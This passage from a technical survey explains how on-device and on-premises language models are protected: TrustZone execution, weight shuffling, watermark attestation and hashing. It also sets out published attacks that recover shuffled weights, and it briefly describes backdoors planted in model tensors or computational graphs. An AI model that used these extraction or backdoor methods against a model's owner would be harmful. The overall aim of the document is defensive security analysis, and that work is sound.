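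The phone could instead lend memory to the secure world whenever the user asks a question. The TZ-LLM team measured how long a simple version of this takes with Llama-3-8B and a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words):

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the software | 2.3 s |
| Free a continuous stretch of memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Read the model from storage | about 4 s |
| Decrypt it | 0.9 s |
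| Process the prompt | 164 s |

Freeing the memory is slow because apps' data is scattered across it, and the operating system has to move that data out of the way. Processing the prompt is also slow because the NPU usually belongs to the normal world, so the secure world has only the main processor.

### Loading one layer ahead

TZ-LLM saves time by doing these steps simultaneously. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so the system can prepare weights before it needs them. While the device calculates with the first layer, it can decrypt the second, read the third from storage and free memory for the fourth. If a calculation is ready while the processor is freeing memory, the system interrupts that job to run the calculation.

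TZ-LLM grows the secure area from one end. The normal operating system frees the next block of memory and copies encrypted weights into it. TZ-LLM then extends the secure area over that block and decrypts the weights there, so they are never readable outside the secure area. A hardware-protected key encrypts the model file's key, and the secure operating system gives the model file's key only to the program that runs the model.

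After the model answers, TZ-LLM erases the blocks and returns them as other apps need memory, starting with the blocks that hold the last layers. The first layers stay in secure memory longest, so if the user asks another question, the device can start calculating with them while it reloads the others.

TZ-LLM also has to share the NPU between the phone's normal software and the secure world. The NPU's driver, the software that controls it, has about 60,000 lines of code, including the parts of Linux it depends on. Moving all of that into the secure world would create many more places for a dangerous bug, and switching between two complete drivers takes 32 milliseconds each time. TZ-LLM instead leaves scheduling and power management to the normal driver and adds a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts the model's jobs and collects the results.

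Before the model runs, the secure driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls. It then waits for any running job to finish before letting the NPU read secure memory. This order ensures that no job planted by the normal world is still running when the weights become readable. The secure driver also rejects jobs that the normal world has repeated or put in the wrong order.

### What the protection costs

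The developers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small single-board computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, an NPU and 16 GB of memory. They ran four models at 8 bits, from TinyLlama (1.0 GB) to Llama-3-8B (7.9 GB), and filled much of the remaining memory to imitate a busy phone. The table gives the ranges across models, and across three benchmarks for the wait:

| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed after that |
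|---|---|---|
| Simple TrustZone version | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected model, loaded for each request | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The extra wait is larger when the protected model is compared with an unprotected one that is already in memory. It was 8.1 to 21.2% on two of the benchmarks, but on the third, which has short chat prompts, the researchers report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times. A short prompt needs so little calculation that the user mostly waits for the weights to load.

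That would be a problem for a translation tool, since travellers mostly translate short sentences. But a device that does little except translate could keep the whole model in secure memory permanently and avoid most of the delay. Doing this on a phone is harder, because the owner wants to use the memory for other apps. Those apps also ran up to 6.7% slower while TZ-LLM was processing a prompt.

These figures would probably differ on a phone, which has different storage and a different NPU. The team read the published driver code for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that the same split would work on them, but it built the system only for Rockchip.

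### When the attacker owns the device

TZ-LLM assumes an attacker who controls the normal operating system and every ordinary app. The attacker may also misuse other chips, send false replies to the secure world, or control other programs inside the secure world. The design trusts the TrustZone hardware, the NPU, the secure operating system, the small NPU driver and the program that runs the model. It relies on secure boot to check this software each time the device starts.

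The developers exclude physical attacks on memory, attacks on the cryptography, attempts to make the model stop working, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. Software in the normal world can observe how much secure memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job runs. The developers say this might reveal the model's structure but not its weights, and they know of no public case of someone using side channels to steal a language model's weights from a device.

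These exclusions matter little if the attacker is a malicious app on somebody else's phone, but a traveller who owns the translator has physical access to its memory chips. TrustZone leaves those chips unencrypted, so a hardware attack can reach the decrypted weights, for example a cold-boot attack, which recovers data that remains in memory after the power goes off. The developers expect future phones to encrypt their memory, which would block such attacks. Until then, one successful laboratory attack on a single translator is enough to leak the model. TrustZone still protects the model better than an ordinary app does, because an attacker can make the first copy from an ordinary app using software alone.

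The developer also has to trust the device's manufacturer, which normally decides which programs may run in the secure world. A dishonest manufacturer could install a program that leaks the weights. The translator's manufacturer already has the original weights, so TrustZone protects the developer only from the reseller and the traveller.

### Disguising most of the model

An app developer usually can't change a phone's secure operating system. Partial shielding, which requires less of the phone, disguises most of the weights and leaves them in ordinary memory, where a fast GPU can use them. The TEE keeps the secret needed to make them work.

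*CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) disguises the weights by shuffling them. A layer multiplies a row of input numbers by a table of weights, called a matrix. If the input is (2, 5, 1) and the first column of the matrix is (3, 1, 4), the first output number is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 15.

| Matrix, row by row | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0), (4, 1, 2) | 2, 5, 1 | 15, 11, 4 |
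| Rows shuffled: (4, 1, 2), (3, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) | 2, 5, 1 | 24, 4, 9 |
| Rows shuffled: (4, 1, 2), (3, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) | 1, 2, 5 | 15, 11, 4 |
| Columns shuffled: (1, 3, 0), (0, 1, 2), (2, 4, 1) | 2, 5, 1 | 4, 15, 11 |

Once its rows are shuffled, the matrix gives the right answer only if the input is shuffled in the same way. If W is the matrix, x the input and π the secret shuffle, then (xπ)(πᵀW) = xW, because π and πᵀ cancel out. Three rows have only six possible orders, but such a matrix in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 rows, which have far too many possible orders to guess the right one.

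The last line of the table shows how CoreGuard avoids using the TEE at every layer. Each shuffled layer ends with a matrix whose columns are shuffled, so it outputs the right numbers in the secret order, ready for the next layer. The TEE has to put the numbers into that order only once per pass through the model.

ShadowNet, an earlier scheme, exchanges data with the TEE for every matrix. Li and colleagues calculate that this takes 448 transfers and about 1.3 GB of data for each token from Llama-3-8B with a 128-token input. CoreGuard needs five transfers and about 20 MB. At 1 GB per second, the speed they assume for a phone, the transfers would take 1.3 seconds per token with ShadowNet and about 0.02 seconds with CoreGuard.

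CoreGuard uses the TEE halfway through the model, so a thief has to rebuild half the model to bypass the protection. If it used the TEE at the very beginning or end, retraining a single layer would be enough. The drawback is that the layers before the halfway point aren't shuffled at all.

A thief could also compare the numbers that enter the TEE with those that leave it. To prevent this, the TEE adds random noise to the numbers and shuffles them before the GPU multiplies them. The TEE then subtracts the noise's effect from the result, finishes the layer's calculation and puts the output into the secret order.

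Li and colleagues tested CoreGuard on four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The locked models scored 0% on every task without the TEE. The researchers then simulated a thief retraining the locked model on a full set of training data. On a reading test, the thief scored 10.0% with the CoreGuard version of Llama-3-8B, compared with 75.9% with the unprotected weights and 9.7% with only the model's design. The TEE did less than 0.0012% of the calculations, and accuracy never changed by more than half a percentage point.

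These figures count calculations and data transfers; the researchers didn't time CoreGuard on a phone. Shuffling may also be hard to combine with compression. *TZ-LLM* says disguises of this general type are incompatible with quantisation, except for one scheme that trains the model specially for it.

### Arrows that keep their direction

The number of possible shuffles protects a model only if the thief has to guess the right one. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that a thief usually doesn't have to, because most companies fine-tune a public language model, which changes its weights only slightly.

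A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The column (3, 4), for example, is an arrow that goes 3 steps across and 4 steps up. Shuffling reorders the arrows, and some schemes also multiply each arrow by a secret number, which changes its length. Neither step changes an arrow's direction, so an attacker can match each disguised arrow to the one in the public model that points almost the same way.

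Wang and colleagues measured the difference in direction between arrows on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. An arrow in the fine-tuned model differed from its counterpart in the public model by 0.0006 on average. The next closest arrow differed by 0.80, so there was almost no risk of mistaking it for the counterpart.

The attack recovered the hidden order with more than 98% accuracy. It worked against all five disguises the researchers tested, including *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier scheme from CoreGuard's lead author. The stolen models scored 1.67 times as high as those of a thief who couldn't see any private weights. Models stolen without any protection in place scored 1.70 times as high. Wang and colleagues didn't test CoreGuard because they consider its disguise the same as TransLinkGuard's.

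CoreGuard's own tests didn't reveal this weakness because the thief in them only retrained the locked weights and never compared them with a public model. Its designers had in mind specialised models trained on private data, with few open alternatives. A thief can't make the comparison if such a model has no public ancestor, but a valuable private model may well have one. Mistral built the model that leaked as miqu from Llama 2, and Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5.

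### ArrowCloak's shared direction

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a better disguise, ArrowCloak. It adds a different amount of one secret arrow to each column before shuffling, which turns every column in a new direction, so the comparison with the public model fails. In the researchers' tests, the attack did only about 10% better than against a model entirely inside the TEE. On a computer with Intel SGX, a TEE for PC and server processors, ArrowCloak cut the response time by a factor of 2.83 compared with running everything in the TEE.

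ArrowCloak lasted a year before *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) broke it. Each column of the matrix looks random by itself, but all of them contain some of the same secret arrow. Statistical analysis across the whole matrix can find and remove this shared component, which restores the old resemblance to the public model.

The attacker needs the disguised weights and the public model the company started from, but doesn't need training data or the ability to run the protected model. Across six combinations of model and task, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.92 to 100% of the hidden order. The three text and image classifiers they rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals in 94.4 to 99.5% of cases. On BERT, a small language model from 2018, the attack took under 12 seconds. All the models tested were small by current standards, though according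 to the analysis, the shared arrow should be easier to find in larger matrices.

ArrowCloak's designers had argued that breaking it would mean solving Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem cryptographers believe is very hard. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction, because the designers had rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to look like LWE but hadn't shown that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Chiang and colleagues had independently found a flaw in the same argument in July 2026. Li and colleagues also appeal to LWE in their case for CoreGuard, so that claim deserves a similar check.

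An obvious repair is to use many secret arrows instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, with a task that has only two possible answers. The last column compares the TEE's extra work with the work of doing all the protected multiplications inside it:

| Secret arrows | Rebuilt model agrees with original | TEE's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
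| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 arrows, the thief does no better than chance. But the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would with all the matrices inside it, so the disguise no longer saves any computation.

### Ten ingredients for the noise

The noise that the TEE adds during a calculation can also reveal the secret. After the GPU multiplies the noisy numbers, the TEE has to subtract the noise's effect, and calculating that effect for fresh noise requires multiplying by the full matrix. For Llama-3-8B, one matrix takes 224 MB, several times TrustZone's usual memory. On a server with Intel SGX, Saini and colleagues found that the first token took 187 seconds with fresh noise.

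One insecure shortcut is to prepare a few noise patterns in advance, say ten, along with their effects. For each calculation, the TEE mixes the ten in new random proportions. This reduced the wait to 3.6 seconds. But the noise covers 14,336 numbers, and a mixture of ten patterns can vary in only ten independent ways, rather than the 14,336 possible with truly random noise. An attacker who has seen enough samples can therefore identify the noise and filter it out.

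Saini and colleagues demonstrated this in February 2026 on their own version of TransLinkGuard with prepared noise. The attacker must control the device and be able to send chosen inputs to the TEE. Recovering one layer's secrets took about 6 minutes for Llama-3-8B and 101 minutes for a 405-billion-parameter model. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model matched the original's score of 82.34% on a mathematics test and produced 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

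This attack doesn't require the target to be derived from a public model, so it also threatens models that a company trained from scratch. Preparing more patterns only makes the attack take proportionally longer.

The researchers didn't test CoreGuard. Its designers say the model's owner can calculate the noise's effect in advance, or the device can do so while idle. This attack would fail if the device used each prepared pattern only once, but the device would then need a constant supply of new patterns. Since CoreGuard adds noise at only one layer, it could perhaps use fresh noise more easily than TransLinkGuard, which adds noise at every layer. The large matrix would still have to pass through a small TEE.

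### Which protection to choose

Researchers are still developing new disguises. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports response times 1.49 times those of an unprotected model, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) proposes another scheme and describes existing ones as either slow or insecure. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, a licensor should not trust a new disguise with a valuable model until other researchers have tried to break it.

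The case for partial shielding also rests on slowdowns of 50 or 112 times, which apply to a TEE that has only the main processor. TZ-LLM weakens that case by giving the secure world the NPU, and after the first token it runs within 5% of the unprotected speed. If the device maker will cooperate, putting the whole model in the secure world is the better choice, because software attackers never see the weights in a usable form. Partial shielding makes more sense for a developer who can't get that cooperation, preferably with a model that wasn't derived from a public one.

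A licensor may also want to confirm remotely that a device is running the right model. In TZ-LLM, the secure world verifies checksums (short values computed from the data) as it loads the weights, because the normal operating system could supply a forged file. If a reseller edits the encrypted file, the translator should therefore not work. But TZ-LLM doesn't include attestation, so the translation model's developer doesn't receive the result of this check.

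Even if it did, the traveller could run a different model in the normal world and put its translations on the screen. To rule that out, the secure world would also have to sign each translation, and the recipient would have to check the signature.

A licensor can verify less when only part of the model is shielded. The device holder can change anything in ordinary memory, and in CoreGuard the first half of the model isn't disguised. CoreGuard's TEE supplies the secret order but doesn't check the GPU's work. Soter, another partial scheme, checks it by mixing in test calculations whose answers the TEE already knows. It builds those tests from ten prepared patterns, so Saini and colleagues could recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with the other calculations. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) instead has the TEE check for a watermark in the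 model's internal calculations while it runs.

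## Checking a model while it runs on an Arm device

AttestLLM uses the TEE only to check the model for a watermark. The model itself stays in ordinary memory, where the device's normal software runs it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed the system for vendors of phones and other Arm devices who want their hardware to run only models they have authorised. It is meant to stop somebody in the supply chain, such as a reseller, from replacing the vendor's model with a different one. On the handheld translator, the substitute might be a worse model, or one that slips hotel recommendations into its answers, and users would complain to the device maker.

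Unlike the watermarks that trace leaked copies, AttestLLM's mark acts as a permit, and a model without the right mark doesn't run.

### Fingerprints for image classifiers

The idea comes from *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a system for much smaller models. DeepAttest gives each device its own fingerprint, a string of bits, and fine-tunes an image classifier until the weights in certain layers encode it. The device's TEE stores the fingerprint and the secret needed to read it. When somebody starts a model, the TEE reads the fingerprint from the weights and stops the program if even one bit is wrong. It checks again whenever a timer fires or the operating system reports a change in the model's memory.

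*Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, a later paper by Chen, Fu and colleagues, describes the misuse that DeepAttest was meant to prevent: an attacker might run a competitor's model on the device or tamper with the installed one, and a customer might keep using the device after the licence has expired. A fingerprint contains no expiry date, so to stop use after expiry the vendor would have to replace the secret in the TEE when the licence ends, which DeepAttest allows even after the device has been sold.

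The largest model in the 2019 tests took up 277 MB. Checking once every 100 images added an average of 7.2% to the running time on an Intel processor. DeepAttest marked only 10 to 13% of each model's weights, so an attacker could try to change only the unmarked ones. DeepAttest makes this harder by storing the weights in a secret, shuffled order. With the researchers' settings, an attacker who overwrites more than 4% of the model at random has at most a 10% chance of missing every marked weight, but one who overwrites less is more likely to miss them all.

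### A mark in every layer

AttestLLM marks every layer of a language model separately. It reads each layer's mark from its activations, the numbers the layer outputs, when the model processes secret texts called triggers.

Zhang and colleagues used 20 bits per layer on average, but gave fewer to layers with large activations, because changes there do more damage to the model's answers. If B is the total number of bits and aᵢ is the largest activation in layer i, that layer receives

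Bᵢ = B × (1/aᵢ) / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … )

Two layers with peak activations of 10 and 30 would therefore divide 40 bits into 30 and 10.

A secret matrix turns the activations into bits. Suppose a layer outputs only three numbers and carries two bits. The secret weights for the first bit are (0.5, −0.5, 1) and those for the second are (0.5, −1, 0.5). The TEE multiplies, adds up and rounds to the nearer of 0 and 1:

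| Layer | Output for the trigger | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As marked | 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 | 0.85 → 1 | 0.10 → 0 |
| Slightly altered | 1.4, 1.1, 0.4 | 0.55 → 1 | −0.20 → 0 |
| Altered more | 1.0, 1.1, 0.4 | 0.35 → 0 | −0.40 → 0 |

The larger change breaks the mark, but the smaller one doesn't. A hash would have caught both.

The vendor inserts the mark in two stages. Before quantisation, it trains each layer to reduce

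L = |S(W′(A)) − B| + α‖W′ − W‖²

where A is the layer's input for a trigger text, W and W′ are the layer before and after marking, S is the secret matrix and B now stands for the bits that the layer should produce. The first term measures the error in the mark. The second penalises changes to the weights, so that the model keeps working as before, and α (0.001 in the tests) sets the size of the penalty. The training adjusts the secret matrix as well as the layer, which presumably reduces the change needed in the weights.

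Quantisation then rounds the weights to whole-number codes, which damages some of the marks. The vendor can't repair them with ordinary training because it relies on adjustments smaller than a whole number. The program instead picks some of the codes, tests a random change and its opposite, and moves the codes in whichever direction brings the layer's output closer to the required bits. It then repeats the process.

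A test on Llama3-1B showed why both stages are necessary. With marks inserted only before quantisation, 97.19% of the bits survived, but two of the 16 layers failed, so a device would have blocked its own vendor's model. With marks inserted only afterwards, every layer passed but the model's perplexity was 10.84, compared with 9.91 when the researchers used both stages. (These figures don't agree with the paper's main results for the same model at 4 bits, so they are only useful for comparing the three methods.)

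### One round of checking

One layer of Llama3-8B takes up roughly 220 MB at 8 bits per weight, several times the memory TrustZone usually has. AttestLLM gets more memory by using a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and can divide a device into isolated virtual machines. The researchers used pKVM, an Android hypervisor, to run the checking program in a protected virtual machine with 512 MB, which serves as AttestLLM's TEE.

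A round begins when a trusted timer in the TEE requests a check. Zhang and colleagues set the default interval at 100 tokens, and suggest about 50 for sensitive uses and 200 to 500 for conversation.

The system then picks a few layers at random. The paper is inconsistent about whether the ordinary software or the TEE makes this choice. The TEE needs to make it, because an attacker who controlled the choice could submit only the untouched layers.

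The device copies the chosen layers into the TEE. The TEE stores an encrypted input for each layer and trigger text, so it can run layer 20, for example, without first running layers 1 to 19. It decrypts the inputs for 16 of the 64 trigger texts, runs the layer on them and decodes the mark. The model continues if every bit is correct; otherwise, the TEE stops it and resets the device.

The TEE copies one layer while it checks others. For Qwen3-4B at 8 bits, this reduced the slowdown from 8.9% to 6.9%.

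An attacker could try to keep an untouched copy of the marked model for the TEE to inspect while running a different one. To prevent this, the hypervisor tracks the memory pages that the running model occupies and blocks the model if anything changes them. It also stops the app if the TEE receives no layers within the expected time.

This ties the checked model to the running one only if the hypervisor monitors the right program. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the hypervisor would recognise a second language model inside an unrelated app while the genuine model keeps passing its checks. The translator's maker could deal with this by allowing no other apps, but a phone maker can't.

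### The chance of missing an altered layer

AttestLLM checks only a few layers per round, so an attacker who alters some layers may be lucky. The chance that every check misses them is

P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

M is the number of layers in the model, t is the number the attacker altered, k is the number checked in each round, and r is the number of rounds. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of selections that contain no altered layer, and raising it to the power r gives the chance that the attacker escapes detection in all r rounds.

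The paper's example is Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The attacker alters four layers, the TEE checks four per round, and a conversation of 1,000 tokens allows 10 rounds. There are 58,905 ways to choose four layers from 36, and 35,960 of them avoid the altered ones. The attacker therefore has a 61% chance of escaping detection in one round, and a 0.61^10, or about 0.7%, chance of escaping it in all ten.

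If the attacker alters only one layer, the chance of escaping a round rises to 32/36, or 89%, and the chance of escaping all ten is about 31%.

| Altered layers (of 36) | Escapes one round | Escapes 10 rounds | Rounds needed to bring this below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 0.7% | 10 |
| 2 | 79% | 9.1% | 20 |
| 1 | 89% | 31% | 40 |

Forty rounds at the default interval take 4,000 tokens. The vendor can use fewer rounds by checking more layers in each, but each round then requires more computation. With eight layers per round, a single altered layer has about an 8% chance of going undetected through ten rounds.

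The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails when the TEE checks it. That is reasonable for a layer from another model, but a small edit may leave every bit of the mark unchanged, as in the second row of the three-number example. More rounds help only if the new trigger texts expose the edit. Liu and Tsai showed in experiments with quantised files that a small set of well-chosen edits can change a model's next word.

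AttestLLM marks only the model's layers, so someone could change another part of the stored file, such as the table that turns words into numbers, and every layer could still have a correct mark.

### Twelve marked models

The researchers marked six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, each in 4-bit and 8-bit versions. They ran the models on an Android 13 device with an eight-core Arm processor and 16 GB of memory.

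Every layer of all twelve marked versions passed, and no layer of the unmarked versions did. The unmarked versions still matched 55 to 81% of the bits, which is why AttestLLM requires a perfect match. Even if each bit had an 81% chance of matching by luck, the chance of four 20-bit layers all passing would be less than one in ten million.

Marking barely harmed the models. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by an average of 0.62% and accuracy on four standard tests fell by 0.09%. At 8 bits, the paper reports that perplexity and accuracy worsened by 0.07% and 0.15%, but the results for the individual models average out to a slight improvement in both.

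| | 4-bit models | 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time per token, AttestLLM | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Extra time per token, everything in the TEE | 472.8% | 626.3% |
| Extra energy per token, AttestLLM | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Extra energy per token, everything in the TEE | 87.8% | 247.2% |

The comparison favors AttestLLM because the baseline loads the model into a small TEE piece by piece and runs it there. TZ-LLM, which includes the neural processor in its TEE, slowed token generation by less than 5%, although it was tested with different models and hardware and took longer to produce the first token. A vendor that can install TZ-LLM also keeps its weights secret, possibly with a smaller slowdown than AttestLLM's.

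The virtual machine could also run the model. In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) extended pKVM to let a protected virtual machine use the device's neural processor, and ran entire networks for object detection and text understanding inside that virtual machine. In the best case, the protected network was 1.36% faster than the unprotected one. These networks were far smaller than a modern language model, which would take up much more of a phone's memory.

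Zhang and colleagues tested tampering on the 8-bit version of Llama3-8B by fine-tuning it on toxic conversations. When they changed four randomly chosen layers out of 32, those four failed and the other 28 passed. The formula gives such a model about a 0.4% chance of passing ten rounds. When they fine-tuned the whole model, all 32 layers failed.

But 84.84% of the bits in the fully fine-tuned model were still correct. On average, about three of each layer's 20 bits were wrong, so a lighter edit might leave some layers with no wrong bits. The researchers didn't look for the smallest edit that AttestLLM can detect. They also didn't try to alter the model while preserving its marks, as an attacker would do to make the translator mistranslate one word.

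### A reseller and an honest operating system

AttestLLM relies on the operating system to report which pages of memory hold the model and whether they have changed. That reliance is hard to justify when a dishonest reseller has the device.

At start-up, the hardware checks the operating system's core and the software that loads the operating system. A modified version of Android installed by a reseller should therefore fail this check before AttestLLM starts. The check doesn't protect against a reseller who exploits a bug in the genuine system while it is running. That reseller could falsify the reports about the model's memory, and the hypervisor might no longer be able to identify the model the device was using.

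Zhang and colleagues call their assumption consistent with earlier work and cite DeepAttest and ASGARD. DeepAttest considers both an honest operating system and a corrupted one, and relies on a secure timer when the system is corrupted. The timer ensures that checks take place, but it can't prove that the weights submitted for checking are the ones in use. ASGARD assumes an attacker who fully controls the ordinary operating system, so it doesn't support the assumption at all.

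The hypervisor could probably do more of this work itself. Moon and colleagues explain that pKVM controls which memory pages each virtual machine can reach, including the one running the ordinary operating system. In principle, pKVM could make the model's pages read-only and detect attempts to change them without relying on the operating system's reports.

Even then, pKVM protects its virtual machines from hostile software but not from people with physical access to the device. The reseller and the traveller both have that access. AttestLLM assumes that the attacker can't manipulate the TEE.

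The paper argues that attacks against the TEE should fail, but it reports no experiments on them. It also argues, without experiments, that forgery should fail, where an attacker makes an unauthorised model produce the correct mark. The forger would need the secret matrix and bits, which AttestLLM encrypts, and the researchers think searching for them would take too much computation. They may be right, but nobody has tested this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that extracting DeepAttest's fingerprint from the TEE through a side channel would make forgery easier, and that slowing the TEE's timer would make the checks less frequent. AttestLLM relies on the same kinds of secret and timer.

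AttestLLM also shuffles the weights in memory, as DeepAttest does, so that an attacker has to search for the right ones to change. This may slow down a malicious app that can't inspect how the model works. It is a weak defence against a reseller who controls the software that runs the model, because that software has to be able to locate every weight.

### Copies and updates

AttestLLM isn't designed to prevent copying, and the model's weights are as readable in memory as those of an ordinary app. A traveller who copies the translation model to a laptop can leave the marks in place, because nothing on the laptop checks them. A developer that licenses its model to the translator's maker therefore gets some assurance that the translators run the right model, but no protection for the weights.

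A copy's marks might help the developer identify it. For this purpose the marks should survive changes to the model, which is almost the opposite of what the TEE's check needs. The fine-tuning test suggests that AttestLLM's marks might work for both, since the fully fine-tuned model still matched 84.84% of the bits while the unmarked version matched 67.71%. The TEE could require a perfect match before running a model, and the developer could accept a looser one when looking for stolen copies. The researchers didn't test this use, and the developer would need the copy's weights and the secrets for reading the marks.

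Authorised changes to the model break the marks just as unauthorised ones do. If the device maker fine-tunes the model to correct some medical terms, it has to mark the new version and send it to every translator with new secrets. DeepAttest provides for updating the secrets, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe an update procedure for AttestLLM. They also list adding LoRA weights among the attacks. Features that run on Gemini Nano use their own LoRA weights, so a phone like that would need a way to authorise each set if it used AttestLLM.

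Because each update needs new secrets, a reseller can't reinstall the previous version once the TEE has deleted the old ones, even though that version's signature is still valid. But if every translator has its own mark, the maker has to mark the model 50,000 times for each update. It could avoid this by using one mark for the whole product line, since it only wants to keep other models out.

### Hashing the weights again

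AttestLLM's TEE could hash the sampled layers instead of decoding their marks. Each layer would be as likely to be sampled as before, but changing any bit in a sampled layer would make the check fail. The TEE would need to store only 32 bytes per layer, or 1,152 bytes for Qwen3-8B, and the vendor wouldn't have to alter the model. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare AttestLLM with hashing, so it is unclear which would be faster on their device.

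A hash can also cover the parts of a model that AttestLLM doesn't mark. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor that requires changing only six of a Qwen model's tensors, in a component that adds stored information to the model's calculations. The researchers built a program that checks the model against a signed list of hashes before loading it. The program accepted the original model and flagged exactly those six tensors in the attacked version. The researchers note that it can't detect changes made after the check.

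Checking the model once, when it loads, is often enough. A reseller who replaces the translator's model changes the stored file, and the TEE would detect this the next time it hashed the file at start-up. It needs to repeat the check only if someone could change the weights in memory after loading. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle on a server whose processor protects a virtual machine's memory. It hashes data once as it loads and then relies on that protection, but if data stays on an unprotected disk, it hashes each piece again when reading it.

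Hashing the 15 GB weights of Llama-3.1-8B took about 27 seconds. This was almost two thirds of the total time in a session with one question, but only 11% in a session with 50. A translation program that runs all day could spread the hashing time over many more requests.

The check at loading is enough only if the hypervisor keeps the model's pages unchanged. AttestLLM already relies on the hypervisor to block the model if they change. If the hypervisor can do this reliably, the periodic checks add little. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to swap the genuine weights back in just before each check.

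Repeated checks make more sense against an attacker who can bypass such protection, for example with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021), from the laboratory behind DeepAttest and AttestLLM, detects these changes with hashes alone. An attacker who wants to ruin an image classifier with a few flipped bits will concentrate on the most sensitive layers, so HASHTAG hashes those layers again each time the classifier runs. It detected every attack in the tests without a false alarm and added less than 1% to the running time on a small GPU.

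HASHTAG is fast partly because its hashes are only 8 bits long. An attacker who changes several values in a layer has a 1 in 256 chance of leaving the hash unchanged. HASHTAG also leaves the less sensitive layers unchecked, which a reseller with a different aim could exploit.

Marking or hashing a model's weights doesn't cover the code that uses them. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes language-model backdoors hidden in the computational graph, the list of operations that the software performs with the weights, and recommends hashing the graph too. AttestLLM's TEE runs the sampled layers itself, so it might not detect an extra operation that software outside the TEE adds between them.

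A watermark has an advantage when the bytes can differ for harmless reasons, as in the numerically identical Arm and x86 files that Liu and Tsai found. A mark that the TEE reads from a layer's output should be the same in both. The translator's maker doesn't need this tolerance, because it knows which file it installed. It could authorise an update by signing a new list of hashes, without sending new secrets. For a vendor that only wants its devices to run approved models, signed hashes and protected memory look simpler than AttestLLM, and they catch smaller changes.

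A newer design, *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the lowest bits of 4-bit weights so that each 256-byte block contains a short cryptographic check that depends on a secret key. A circuit on the chip verifies the blocks every time it reads them from memory, and doesn't let a result leave the chip until it has verified all the weights used to compute it. Because the circuit checks every block it reads, an attacker can't rely on a random sample missing a change to a single layer.

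The embedded checks raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. In simulations with a small Qwen model, they added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design that stores its checks separately. But SILK needs a new circuit in the chip, so a vendor can't add it to devices it has already sold. It also doesn't hide the weights, and Qi and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model.

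## Gemini on servers that Google does not own

Google could tolerate losing a copy of Gemini Nano, but losing a copy of one of its larger Gemini models would do it much more harm. Most customers use these larger models over the internet, while the weights stay with Google. But some banks, hospitals and governments can't or won't send their data to another company. On 22 April 2026 Cirrascale Cloud Services, which runs AI hardware for other organisations, announced that it would supply Gemini to such customers on a server that can work without a connection to Google or the internet.

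VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) is based on an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers. It describes a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. The customer can keep the server in its own building or in one of Cirrascale's data centres. "Google doesn't own this hardware," Driggers said; either Cirrascale or the customer does.

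VentureBeat presents this as separate from Google Distributed Cloud, Google's range of systems for customers' own premises, but Cirrascale sells it as "Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud". *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of that range. The connected version can run on the customer's own hardware, while the air-gapped version is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. Google does not necessarily own the hardware it supplies, as Shirodkar (2025) wrote for Google that customers could buy the NVIDIA systems for Gemini from Google or from other sellers. Both companies' accounts can therefore be true, but a customer that wants to stay offline probably can't use just any server.

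It is also unclear which Gemini model the customer gets. Driggers called it "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing. Sambi mentioned only the latest Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, which were available in preview. A complete Flash model would fit both descriptions.

Other proprietary models besides Gemini also run on customers' premises. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use its hardware to protect a model's weights this way, and that the voice AI company Deepgram does the same with the security company Fortanix.

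### A model that disappears with the power

Driggers told VentureBeat that Gemini stays entirely in volatile memory. "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," he said. If anyone violates the server's protections, the server switches itself off, records a marker and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

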